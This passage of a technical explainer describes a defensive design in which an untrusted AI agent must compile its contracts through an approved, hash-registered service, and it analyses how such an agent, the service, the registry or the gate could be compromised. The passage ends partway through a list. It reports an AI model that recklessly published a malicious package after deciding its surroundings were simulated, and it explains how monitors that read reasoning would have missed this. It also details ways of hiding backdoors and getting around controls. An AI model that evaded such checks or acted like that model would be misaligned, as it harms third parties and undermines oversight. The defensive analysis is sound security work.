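# Making an untrusted AI agent compile through a registered, hash-anchored service

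## What the rule is, and the four conditions it depends on

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many write software, and some can also deploy it. One proposal for limiting the harm such an agent can do is to bar it from producing executable code. The agent instead writes its program in a human-readable language and sends the text to a separate compilation service. People have approved that service beforehand and published a fingerprint of its code, and only the service's output may run. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out this rule for agents that write contracts on a blockchain, though the rule's parts are older and come from work on software supply chains, secure hardware and cryptographic proof.

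When the rule works, anyone can establish which source code the running program came from and which compiler translated it. The rule doesn't establish whether that source code was harmless.

### Source, bytecode and digests

Programmers write source, the human-readable text of a program, with descriptive names and comments. A machine cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into low-level instructions. Instructions for a virtual machine, a processor simulated in software, are called bytecode. The most relevant virtual machine here is the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain and on others modelled on it. In EVM bytecode, the hexadecimal byte 33 fetches the address of the program's caller, and 14 tests whether two values are equal. A line of source that lets only the buyer release a payment becomes a short string of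 such bytes, without the names and comments.

A blockchain is a ledger that a group of computers keeps jointly, with no single owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) classes blockchains as "trusted computers", systems designed to ensure that a program does what its code dictates, or to let outsiders check afterwards whether it did. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. Blockchain payments are generally irreversible, and a trap in a contract's code can empty the contract before anyone has time to object.

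A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Keccak-256, the function Ethereum uses, returns 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different digest. The rule depends most on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than 32-byte strings, but finding one by trial takes about 2^128 attempts. In practice, then, a digest identifies one exact sequence of bytes. The digest of a program's own bytes is called its code hash.

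A digest is no help if the agent can replace it. Anchoring a digest means recording it where the agent cannot change it and others can read it, such as on a blockchain or in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions. The registry is the list of approved compilation services with their anchored code hashes.

### How an agent comes to be compromised

An agent is compromised if an adversary steers its actions or if it pursues a harmful aim without any adversary. The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which an adversary plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, on which attack success rates reached 84.30%.

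*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for agents that browse, in which the agent finishes its whole program before it visits any untrusted site. Content that arrives later may alter the data the program handles, but it cannot add an instruction or a tool call. The remedy helps less when the agent's job is to write a contract, because the agent usually has to read something first (the request, a library's documentation, or somebody else's contract), and whatever it reads before it finishes can shape the program.

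The model can also be the weak point. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) compares this risk to the one in Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, which showed that a trojan horse in a compiler's binary can copy itself into every later compilation and leave no trace in any source file. Tampering with a model's weights, or with the connection through which an agent reaches the model, could likewise spread unnoticed through every program the agent writes. The weights are as opaque as a compiler binary, and a third party updates them. Ruan and Zhang note that one provider may serve many agents, so a single tampered model could compromise all of them at once, and only under trigger conditions that the attacker picks. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials doesn't need to tamper with the model, because requests that carry those credentials look like the agent's own.

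*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a case with no adversary. The instructions for a security exercise told Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no goal beyond the assigned task. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-created this kind of situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

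Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the upload. Monitors that block actions as they happen did well. Those that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because they concluded from it that nothing real was at stake. This is some reason to want a barrier that does not depend on judging the agent's intentions. A compilation rule would not have made the package harmless, and Python packages are often distributed as source code anyway. But a check that let only packages built by an approved service reach those fifteen systems would have put a step controlled by someone else between the model and its targets.

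Accepting executable code from a compromised agent is especially risky because reviewers read source while machines run bytecode. Ron and Monperrus (2026) observe in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that ordinary compilation does not guarantee that a binary came from the source published with it. Often the recipient cannot tell which compiler produced it. An agent that supplies both the source and the bytecode can show reviewers a clean payment contract and deploy bytecode with an extra branch. Ruan and Zhang list such hidden execution paths among the things a compromised agent could embed, along with an audit trail that appears compliant.

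### The payment contract and the four conditions

Suppose an agent for a company that buys goods writes a contract that holds the company's money and pays the supplier once the company confirms delivery. The agent submits the contract's source, S, to the compilation service, which runs the compiler C and returns the bytecode B. A deployment gate, which decides whether compiled code goes into use, then admits B. The digests of the three files are h(S), h(C) and h(B). S includes the compiler settings, such as optimisation level, because they affect the output. C(S) means whatever C produces from S.

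Along with B, the service issues a compilation record, which states that the compiler with digest h(C) turned the source with digest h(S) into output with digest h(B). The wording can closely follow the certificate in *Attestable Audit* (2026), which states that source with a given digest, under a build configuration with a given digest, "yields a build artifact" with a given measurement, which corresponds to h(B). The gate then checks that the record's compiler digest is in the registry and that the hash of the bytes it receives matches the record's output digest.

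For all this to mean anything, four conditions have to hold:

1. The registered h(C) belongs to the compiler that people meant to approve.
2. The compilation record is true.
3. The code that runs has the digest h(B), and keeps it.
4. There is no other route to deployment.

Condition 2 has the largest technical literature. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give identical bytes, anyone can compile S again and compare the results. The service can instead run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and signs a statement, called an attestation, about what ran there. Or it can run inside a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. *Kettle* (2026) describes a trade-off between rebuilding and secure hardware, in which the hardware saves people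 the work of rebuilding but requires them to trust it and its chain of attestations.

### Why the conditions give B = C(S)

Let X be the code that handles the company's payments at a given moment. By condition 4, X came through the gate, so it has a record containing a source digest s, a compiler digest c that appears in the registry, and an output digest b. By condition 3, X still has the digest that the gate checked, so h(X) = b. By condition 2, a program with digest c took a source with digest s and produced an output with digest b. By condition 1, c = h(C), where C is the compiler people meant to approve.

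So far the argument has only matched digests, and collision resistance turns them into files. Nobody can have found a second program with the digest h(C), so the program that ran was C. Reviewers have a copy of S, can compute h(S) and can see that it equals s, so the text that went in was S. The output was therefore C(S), which gives

h(X) = b = h(C(S)),

and by collision resistance once more X = C(S). The running code is B, and B = C(S). If C can produce different bytes on different runs, the conclusion weakens slightly: B is one of the outputs that C gives for S.

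This argument requires the hash to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two files with the same digest. The agent writes S, so without this property it could search for two sources that share a digest, show one to the reviewers and compile the other. If someone else had fixed S in advance, it would be enough that nobody could find a second file matching its digest.

News in December 2026 raised the question of whether that assumption still holds. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. One of those standards builds its signatures from hash functions alone. This is only indirect evidence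 that modern hash functions are unaffected, because the scheme relies on weaker properties than collision resistance. Ethereum's researchers had relied on a similar assumption shortly before the announcement. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reported that their choice for the post-quantum upgrade builds on a hash Ethereum already uses.

Signatures look less secure than hashes. On Ethereum, registry administrators authorise their entries with elliptic-curve signatures, and a service may sign its records the same way. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the US government's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. That is an inference, and a later statement from the Ethereum Foundation counts against it, at least for Ethereum. According to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation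 says widely used cryptography is weak*, the foundation considers the blockchain and ordinary wallets safe, but believes today's computers can attack a system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. If someone learned to forge the signatures, this would undermine conditions 1 and 2, but the digests would still identify the same files.

### What happens when one condition fails

Each condition supports one step of the derivation, and an attacker who breaks any one of them can get a different program into use even if the other three hold.

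The first condition concerns the registry. If it contains h(C′), where C′ behaves like C except that it adds a hidden withdrawal to every contract that holds money, then the company runs C′(S) even though the record is true, the digests match, and nobody has bypassed the gate. Reading the compiler's source may not reveal the added behavior, because Thompson's trick leaves it only in the binary.

The record can be false even when the registry is correct. Whoever controls the service could compile a different source, or compile S properly and edit the result, and then issue a record with h(S), h(C) and the digest of the resulting bytes. Both of the gate's comparisons would still succeed.

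When condition 3 fails, the gate checks B, but the payments run on something other than B. Someone may swap the file between the check and the deployment. The swap may also come a month later, because some contracts pass their work to a second contract whose address an administrator can change. The words "and keeps it" cover this later swap.

Condition 4 is easy to overlook. On a public blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can generally deploy bytecode. An agent with an ordinary account key can therefore skip the service, deploy its own contract and direct the company's payments to it. The compilation records in the archive would all still be accurate, but none would cover the contract that now holds the money.

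Ron and Monperrus, who compile programs inside a zkVM, reach a similar list. They consider tampering with the source, the compiler and the compiled output, and also replay, in which an attacker presents an old, valid proof alongside new code. Compiler tampering violates condition 1 or 2, and source tampering violates condition 2. Output tampering and replay both leave the running code with a digest that is not in the record, which violates condition 3. In their work, the party that builds and the party that checks agree on the right compiler as a preliminary step. They do not cover bypassing the check, and in their setting they do not need to, because the person who verifies the proof also decides whether to run the program. On a blockchain nobody has both roles by default, so somebody has to build a gate that enforces the check.

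### What the agent still chooses

The derivation doesn't restrict S, so the agent can write a payment contract that sends the money to a stranger whenever the invoice number ends in certain digits. C translates that clause faithfully into B, and all four conditions still hold. Ron and Monperrus acknowledge that their proofs establish how code was produced, whereas proof-carrying code, an older technique, establishes properties of what code does. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about fetching data from the web, where a trusted computer can guarantee which site a weather report came from but not that the report is correct.

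Condition 1 also doesn't rule out compiler bugs, because it requires only that the compiler be the one people meant to approve. A well-informed agent could write innocent-looking source that such a bug turns into something harmful, and B = C(S) would still hold.

Under the rule, compiler bugs aside, the agent has to put any theft into text that people can read. This helps the company only if somebody actually reads the same S whose digest is in the record.

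### Who has to be compromised

Ruan and Zhang argue that compromising the agent is no longer enough to plant an undetectable backdoor, because the attacker must compromise the compilation service at the same time. This is true for an attacker who starts from the agent and wants a backdoor that is absent from the source. But someone who controls only the service can add a backdoor to a good S, and the registry's administrators or whoever runs the gate can do comparable damage.

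The table below lists the cases for the payment contract. It assumes that the service's record is trusted without a proof, attestation or routine rebuild to confirm it, and that compromising one party gives no power over another.

| Compromised | Conditions that fail | What the attacker can do | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | None | Write a malicious S | B = C(S) |
| Service | 2 | Add a backdoor to any contract it compiles | The running code matches its record; recompiling S with C exposes the backdoor |
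| Registry administrators | 1 | Approve a rigged compiler C′ | Records stay true, so B = C′(S); the new registry entry is public |
| Gate | 3 and 4 | Admit code that has no record, or replace B | Outsiders can see that the running code matches no record |
| Agent and service | 2 | Pair a clean S with a backdoored B, or withhold S from anyone who wants to recompile it | The right h(C) in the registry; a match between record and running code |
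| Agent and administrators | 1 | Write a harmless-looking S that sets off a trap in C′ | True records that point to C′; the public registry entry |
| Agent and gate | 3 and 4 | Deploy bytecode of the agent's own making | The absence of a matching record |
| Service and administrators | 1 and 2 | Approve any compiler and issue any record | The agent can still supply S, and anyone with a trusted copy of C can recompile it |
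| Service and gate | 2, 3 and 4 | Run any code, with a false record to match | The right h(C) in the registry; recompiling S exposes the mismatch |
| Administrators and gate | 1, 3 and 4 | Run any code, or approve a rigged compiler to produce it | True records of what the service compiled; the public registry entry |

B = C(S) is safe only in the first row. The rule protects against a compromised agent, but it makes the company depend on three more parties. This looks like a good tradeoff because a compiler is a fixed program that people can hash, test and rebuild, and it takes no instructions from web pages. An agent's behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read and on inputs that nobody can list in advance. Better evidence for the record improves the tradeoff further. If the gate requires a sound proof of compilation, a compromised service cannot pass off edited bytes as C(S), and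 the only risk left in the "Service" row is delay if the service refuses to work.

Much of the last column describes detection, which may come too late for a contract that pays out irreversibly. A company that relies on outsiders to recompile S needs them to do so before anyone puts money into the contract.

In an ordinary company, the assumption most likely to fail is that compromising one party gives no power over another. If the agent's cloud account also holds the key that edits the registry, the "Agent and administrators" row applies as soon as an attacker takes over the agent. If the account can deploy contracts directly, condition 4 fails before any attack begins.

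## Deciding what the agent may submit

The compiler will faithfully translate any theft that the agent writes into S, but the compilation service can make such a theft harder to write by limiting what it accepts. It can accept any program in an ordinary programming language, accept only programs in a restricted language, or offer a template with blanks for the agent to fill in. Tighter limits leave less room for a trap, but they also make it harder for an honest agent to write the contract the company needs.

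### The payment contract under each limit

With free source, the agent writes the payment contract in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. It decides who can call each function, when money moves and where it goes, and which other contracts this one relies on. It can add a function that lets somebody replace the code later. Solidity also permits inline assembly, which lets the author write EVM instructions almost directly. An ordinary "if" statement is enough to pay a stranger when the invoice number ends in certain digits. A careful reviewer can find it, but a compromised agent can choose names, comments and layout that mislead the reviewer.

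A restricted language with no inline assembly, no unbounded loops and no way to replace code prevents several of these tricks and leaves reviewers fewer places to look. The invoice-number clause is usually still possible, because a language for payments can hardly do without comparisons and transfers. Designers could also allow transfers only to a party that the contract names as the supplier. If they keep adding restrictions like this, the language eventually becomes a template with some optional clauses.

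With a template, people write the contract once and leave blanks for the buyer, the supplier, the amount, the deadline and the person who confirms delivery. The agent can no longer write the invoice-number clause, because the template has no blank for it. It can still enter a stranger's address as the supplier's, or name an accomplice as the person who confirms delivery.

| Can the agent choose this? | Free source | Restricted language | Template |
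|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's address and the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone else fills them in |
| Who confirms delivery | Yes | Yes | Only if there is a blank for it |
| An extra condition on the invoice number | Yes | Usually | No |
| Calls to other contracts | Yes | Those the language allows | Those in the template |
| A way to replace the code later | Yes | If the language has one | If the template has one |
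| Raw machine instructions | Yes, through inline assembly | No | No |
| The names and comments reviewers read | Yes | Yes | No |

Templates also reduce how much depends on the compiler. If the contract stores the values that fill its blanks, the service can compile the template once, and every later contract has the same bytecode with different stored values. People can then take their time inspecting that bytecode. An agent that knows of a compiler bug can't exploit it, because the agent no longer writes the source that would trigger the bug.

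### AgentCity's templates and the equality check

Ruan and Zhang chose templates for AgentCity. Agents vote on proposals that split a job into tasks, and a system-provided agent called the Codifier turns each approved proposal into a contract. The Codifier takes a template from a versioned registry and fills in each task's required capabilities, budget, deadline and quality threshold. It has no discretion over the contract's logic.

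A deterministic program then compares each parameter of the new contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if any of them differ. Suppose the company approved 10,000 for a supplier at a certain address. If the Codifier enters 100,000 or a different address, the program rejects the contract, and nobody has to judge whether the mismatch was an error or an attack.

This works only if the approved proposal stores its terms as data fields. AgentCity's proposals start in natural language, and a program can't test a budget of "about ten thousand, less if they're late" for equality. Someone has to turn the prose into fields before the vote. If the reference values came from the formal specification that the Codifier writes, a compromised Codifier could put the same wrong address in both the specification and the values being checked, and the check would pass.

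The comparison also doesn't assess whether the approved values were sensible. Ruan and Zhang rate it a high risk that someone will choose parameters that are within the valid range but favour an attacker, and they estimate that human reviewers would notice 40–60% of such cases. For the payment contract, the simplest protection is to take the supplier's address from the company's own supplier list, so the agent never enters it.

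It is less clear how strictly the template limits the Codifier. Ruan and Zhang warn in an appendix that a tampered model behind the Codifier could produce bytecode with a backdoor in its logic, which an agent that could only fill in blanks could not do. Their pseudocode for sending work to the compilation service logs the digest of the input and checks that the service is the required one, but it does not check that the input is a completed template. Anyone who builds this design should make the service reject any input that is not.

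Templates become a limitation when the company's business changes. A template for a single delivery cannot handle a partial refund, an arbitrator or goods that arrive in three shipments, so people have to write and review a new one. AgentCity reduces this problem by making one of the parameters a graph that sets out the tasks, their order and the service that handles each, so agents can build long workflows from fixed parts. But such a graph can be very large (the default limit is 500 tasks per deployment batch, and a graph may take several batches), and at that size it is effectively a program. The equality check confirms that the Codifier copied the graph correctly, but a reader still has to work out what the graph does.

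### Sierra, Starknet's restricted form

Starknet is a network that runs smart contracts in batches and posts cryptographic proofs of the results to Ethereum. In March 2023 it introduced a restricted form for contracts called Sierra (Safe Intermediate Representation). Developers write contracts in Cairo, compile them to Sierra on their own machines and submit the Sierra version. The network's operator, the sequencer, orders transactions into blocks and compiles Sierra into Casm, the machine-level code that the network runs.

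Developers used to submit Casm directly, but according to Starknet's *Sierra*, some Casm cannot be proven. "Assert 0=1" is a valid instruction, but no proof exists for a run that contains it. Because the sequencer couldn't put such a transaction in a block or charge for it, and couldn't detect one without first doing the work, an attacker could keep it busy without paying.

The Sierra compiler avoids this by producing only a subset of Casm in which every run can be proved, whatever the input. Failures that would once have stopped the program at an assertion now lead to an ordinary branch. Replacing assertions with branches was not enough, however. For example, an older library function searched a list by taking a hint about the item's position from the prover, the party that produces the proof, and then asserting that the item was there. If that assertion became a branch, a dishonest prover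 could give a wrong hint to make a listed item appear to be missing. The safe version has to check the whole list before it can report that the item is absent.

According to Cairo's reference documentation, every Sierra function returns, no program loops forever, and programs always use the built-in library functions correctly. Each program counts its own steps and returns when it reaches a limit, which rules out endless loops. Starknet also restricts which library functions a contract may use, according to its *Sierra IR*, and contracts cannot supply their own hints.

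These guarantees protect the network but do little for the company with the payment contract. A Sierra contract that pays a stranger will finish on time and yield a valid proof. A Starknet system call also lets a contract replace its own code, so Sierra doesn't ensure that the running code still matches the digest the gate checked. The developer also supplies a description of the contract's functions, and Starknet doesn't enforce its accuracy. A compromised agent could label the payee's address as an invoice reference, and any software that relies on the description would show the company the wrong label.

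Sierra is also much harder to read than Cairo, and the network does not need the Cairo text. If the company's reviewers read Cairo, the step from Cairo to Sierra must also use an approved compiler, because otherwise the agent can show them one program and submit another.

Starknet's proofs cover the execution of Casm but not the translation from Sierra to Casm. Starkli's *Declaring classes*, a guide to a command-line tool for the network, points out that a malicious sequencer could therefore present any code as the compiler's output. To prevent this, the developer also compiles the Sierra program locally and signs the digest of the expected Casm. According to Starknet's *Version notes*, the network still required this digest in December 2025, when it switched to a new hash function and began rejecting submissions that used the old one. Starknet's *Compiled class hash* leaves a proof of the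 compilation step to the future.

The signed digest protects an honest developer from a dishonest sequencer. When the developer is a compromised agent, the sequencer must provide the protection by compiling the Sierra itself and refusing any digest that doesn't match. It cannot assume that the agent compiled anything, because Starkli lets advanced users skip compilation and type in a digest. An agent and a sequencer that worked together could run Casm that wasn't compiled from any Sierra program. In its review of 2025, Starknet reported that three sequencers took turns and that StarkWare, the company that developed the network, ran all of them, so users were still trusting one company, though it planned to open the role to others in 2026.

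### Edge's separate compilation process

Browser makers have also had to ensure that a program that handles hostile input cannot create code. Browsers translate a web page's JavaScript into native machine code while the page runs, which is known as just-in-time compilation. The process that displayed the page therefore needed permission to create executable memory. Attackers who found a bug in that process could use the same permission to load their own code.

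Microsoft (2017) changed its Edge browser so that the Windows kernel stopped a page's process from creating new executable memory or altering existing code. Microsoft moved the just-in-time compiler into a separate process with its own sandbox, which compiled the JavaScript and placed the result in the requesting process's memory. The page's process could therefore request compiled code but not produce it, like an agent under the compilation rule.

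To close other routes, Microsoft also barred the page's process from loading libraries without an approved signature and from starting child processes, which might have run under weaker rules. The protection was off when certain incompatible extensions were present, and on many machines with older graphics drivers. Even where it was on, an attacker could string together fragments of legitimate code already in memory to make it do something it wasn't written to do. Similarly, an agent that can only use approved templates could try to combine several harmless contracts into a harmful arrangement.

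Fratric (2018), of Google's security team Project Zero, later found several flaws in the compilation process itself. These have since been fixed, but Fratric expected similar designs to have similar problems. A compilation service should therefore treat every request as a possible attack on itself.

### Settings, dependencies and build scripts

A request to a compilation service contains a compiler version and settings as well as source code. Reproducing a contract's bytecode requires the same version and settings. *Common Verification Errors*, a help page from Etherscan, a site where people check published source against deployed contracts, lists differences in these as common causes of a mismatch. A compromised agent that chooses the version can also request an old compiler with a known bug. The service should therefore fix the version and settings itself, or offer a short list of approved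 combinations, and the compilation record should include the combination used.

Dependencies are code written by other people that a program imports. The payment contract will probably import a library for handling tokens. If S specifies only the latest version of that library, the code that the compiler reads can change while h(S) stays the same. To prevent this, the service can require each request to include every imported file, or at least its digest, and build with the network switched off. Reviewers need these files too, because an agent could import a doctored library whose name differs from the real one's by one letter.

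Build scripts are more dangerous because they run during the build, and many build tools execute whatever commands a project supplies. Hardhat, a common tool for Ethereum contracts, keeps its settings in a JavaScript file, so loading the settings runs code. If the agent supplied that file, the agent's code runs inside the compilation service before the compiler starts.

The service's recorder computes the digests and issues the compilation record. If the script runs in the same environment as the recorder, it can change the digests in memory, or copy the signing key and issue records for any bytecode. The service's records would then be worthless, even though it would still have its registered code hash.

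To keep the agent's code apart from the recorder, the service runs the build only in an inner sandbox, a second isolated environment such as a small virtual machine. The recorder computes the digests of all the inputs before any of the agent's code runs. It then copies the inputs into the sandbox, which has no network connection and no access to the signing key or the recorder's memory, and starts the build. When the build finishes, the recorder shuts the sandbox down so that no leftover process can alter the files, and only then takes out the output and computes h(B). Finally, it destroys the sandbox, because a file left in a cache could affect the next customer's build. Build systems that rely on hardware attestation need the same separation, since an attestation identifies the software that was loaded and can miss what a script did to it later.

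The inner sandbox protects the record from tampering, but it can't make the script use the compiler. A script could take finished bytecode that the agent had hidden in the source files and copy it into the output folder. Every digest in the record would be correct, even though the agent had written the bytecode itself. For the payment contract, the service can refuse scripts altogether and call the compiler directly, because the Solidity compiler accepts a single document with all the sources and settings. For larger projects that can't be built without a script, people should write the script and register its digest along with the compiler's.

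### Type-checking code where it will run

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an option between free source and a template. Programmers write most of the program but leave gaps, stating the type of value each gap must produce, such as a number or a list of names. When the running program reaches a gap, a language model writes code for it in the programming language Scala. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had written it there. If the code passes, it runs, and if it fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

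The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that finds such errors only at run time, the subtraction would already have happened.

An optional extra check limits which files, network connections and other resources the code can use, by making each one a value that the code must hold first. Code given only a read-only file can read it but cannot send the contents anywhere, even if the model follows a prompt injection. For the payment contract, people could write everything except the test of whether a delivery is complete. The agent would write that test, and its code could access only the delivery record. A compromised agent could then release the money too early,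 but only to the supplier.

Zhao and colleagues trust the compiler, the runtime, and the surrounding program, but treat the model as potentially hostile. Scala code can get around the checks by looking up functions by name while the program runs or by launching an outside process, so they recommend a compiler setting that forbids both. A compilation service that copied this approach would need the surrounding program as input, because the same few lines can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another that gives them access to more.

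The checking lowers performance somewhat. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, and questions needed 0.7 retries on average. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the same model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", which understates a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap was smaller for a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. The researchers expect that training models to write typed code will improve the results.

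### Finishing the program before reading untrusted content

One proposal is that a browsing agent should complete its program before it visits any untrusted site. This restricts when the agent can write its program, but not the language it uses. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, to estimate how often this is feasible, but did not test an agent. They judged that all the tasks could be done this way, given suitable interfaces to the websites, and that 81% needed no language model once the program was running.

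*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes a Python program from the user's request and a catalogue of each site's operations, tests the program on mock data, and only then runs it on the live site. The paper compares Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. One has only a browser, and the other can also use the sites' programming interfaces.

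| | Baya | Step-by-step agent with interfaces | Step-by-step agent with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Successful prompt-injection attacks | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |

The completion rates come from 581 tasks in a revised version of WebArena, and the attack rates from a separate security benchmark, WASP. About half of Baya's lead over the browser-only agent came with access to the interfaces alone. To provide that access, Chow and colleagues went through each site by hand, documented its operations and wrote new ones where the site's own interface was inadequate. The approach can't handle a request to open an email and follow the instructions in it, because the agent can't write the program until it has read the email.

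The zero covers attacks that make an agent do something outside its task. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the values a task uses, which matter a great deal for the payment contract. An agent could finish the contract before opening the supplier's invoice, then read the supplier's address from a forged invoice. The money would go to the forger even though no new instruction had entered the program.

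The compilation service cannot determine from S what the agent read before writing it. But whoever controls the agent's network access could ensure that the agent writes S before reading outside content, by requiring it to anchor h(S) before its outside connection opens. The agent would then have to write S using only the company's request and trusted documentation, which is realistic for a standard purchase.

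Error messages can undo this separation. When a program fails on the live site, Baya gives the model only restricted diagnostics, because an attacker could put instructions in the text of an error. Compilers often quote the faulty line, which may come from an imported library. A compilation service can avoid the problem by returning only an error code and a line number, but the agent will probably need more attempts to fix its mistakes.

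## Identifying the compiler and registering its hash

Condition 1 requires the registered h(C) to belong to the compiler that people meant to approve. This can fail in two ways. The hash may omit something that affects the output, or it may cover everything but identify a compiler that somebody has rigged.

### What the hash covers

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, treats a compiler's output as depending on the source, the compiler's executable file, the environment it runs in, and other inputs such as run-time libraries or random numbers. Writing the output as C(S) therefore assumes that h(C) and h(S) together identify everything that affects the output.

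Suppose the registry holds only the digest of the executable of solc, the Solidity compiler. Some older Windows builds of solc came with separate library files that the compiler loads each time it starts. An attacker who controls the service replaces one of these libraries with a version that tampers with the compiler's work in memory. When solc compiles the payment contract, the altered library removes the check that lets only the buyer release the money. The digests of solc and S are still correct, but anyone can now release the payment. Most solc builds avoid this problem because they are static, with the libraries inside the executable.

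A static solc still takes settings, including remappings, which tell the compiler to read an imported file from a different place. If a launch script supplies the remappings and nobody hashes the script, an attacker can edit it so that the payment contract imports a doctored token library. To catch this, the service must compute h(S) over the exact settings and files that the compiler receives.

Hashing a larger object covers more of these inputs:

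| What people hash | What the digest covers | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler binary | The executable file | Separate libraries, settings, imported files |
| Container image | The compiler with its libraries and scripts | The host's kernel, start-up options, folders mounted from the host |
| Launch measurement of a virtual machine | Firmware, kernel, kernel options and system image | Anything the machine loads after launch |
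| zkVM program identifier | The code and data of a compiler built for the zkVM | The compiler's input, including settings and imported files |

A container image packages a program with the files it needs. The Solidity project publishes one for solc under the tag "stable", which moves to each new release, so a registry should hold the image's digest rather than its tag. The project's example command mounts a folder from the host, and the image's digest doesn't cover that folder's files. Sending solc all its input in a single document removes the need for the folder.

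A launch measurement is a digest that the processor computes as a virtual machine starts. *Kettle* includes the kernel's start-up options in this measurement because an option can switch off a security feature without changing the kernel. The measurement also covers firmware, so one release can have several valid measurements, and an allow-list must state the platform and firmware level for each. Kettle records the project's compiler separately, as one of the build's inputs, so a gate that relies on Kettle must check both the measurement and the compiler's digest.

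For a zkVM, Ron and Monperrus use an identifier computed from the code and data segments of the compiler's binary. The source code is an input, so the identifier stays the same across compilations. The identifier doesn't cover the software that verifies the proofs, so the registry needs to specify that software too.

Wheeler counts a library as part of the compiler if it runs during compilation, and as part of the source if the compiler only reads it as data. So h(C) should cover the libraries that solc loads, and h(S) should cover the token library that the payment contract imports.

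### Thompson's compiler

A complete hash can still identify a dishonest compiler, such as one that carries the self-copying trojan horse from Ken Thompson's lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used a compiler for the language C that was itself written in C. The attack has four steps:

1. Alter the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it.
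2. Add a second alteration that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations.
3. Compile the altered source with the ordinary compiler, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another rigged compiler. Wheeler says that Karger and Schell had described the same danger ten years earlier in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system.

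The Solidity team writes solc in C++, so solc doesn't compile itself and can't pass the trick on to later versions by itself. But a rigged C++ compiler could recognise solc's source and insert code that makes solc add a hidden withdrawal to payment contracts. It could also recognise its own source and preserve the attack. Everyone who downloaded the resulting solc would compute the same digest, and it would match the registered one even though the program was rigged.

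The same problem affects other registries of programs. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) propose *ERC-8354*, a draft Ethereum standard for proving that an agent's action complied with a secret policy. Its registry holds an identifier for the program that applies the policy. They warn that "a deviant interpreter is faithful to itself", meaning that if the program consistently applies the wrong rule, its proofs still verify.

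### Rebuilding the compiler

The usual first check is a reproducible build of the compiler. Its publisher releases the source, the exact build tools and the instructions, and several people build it on their own machines. If every build has the hash h(C), this rules out an attacker who tampered only with the publisher's build machine or replaced the finished file.

Small differences in procedure can invalidate the comparison. Solidity's instructions for rebuilding a release are to use the source archive attached to it. Building from a copy of the code repository produces a pre-release version of solc, which sets a flag in the bytecode of every contract it compiles. An honest rebuilder who starts from the repository could therefore get a different compiler and different contract bytecode.

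Reproducible builds don't detect Thompson's attack if all the rebuilders use the same rigged C++ compiler, because they will all produce the same rigged solc and agree on its digest.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Suppose the publisher built solc with GCC, a widely used set of compilers. Let C be the published solc binary, and let T be a different compiler that can compile GCC's source. The check then goes as follows:

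1. Rebuild solc with the publisher's GCC and confirm that the result is C. If it isn't, some input to the build is still uncontrolled.
2. Compile GCC's source with T, which gives a new GCC binary, G.
3. Compile solc's source with G, which gives C₁.
4. Compare C₁ with C, byte for byte.

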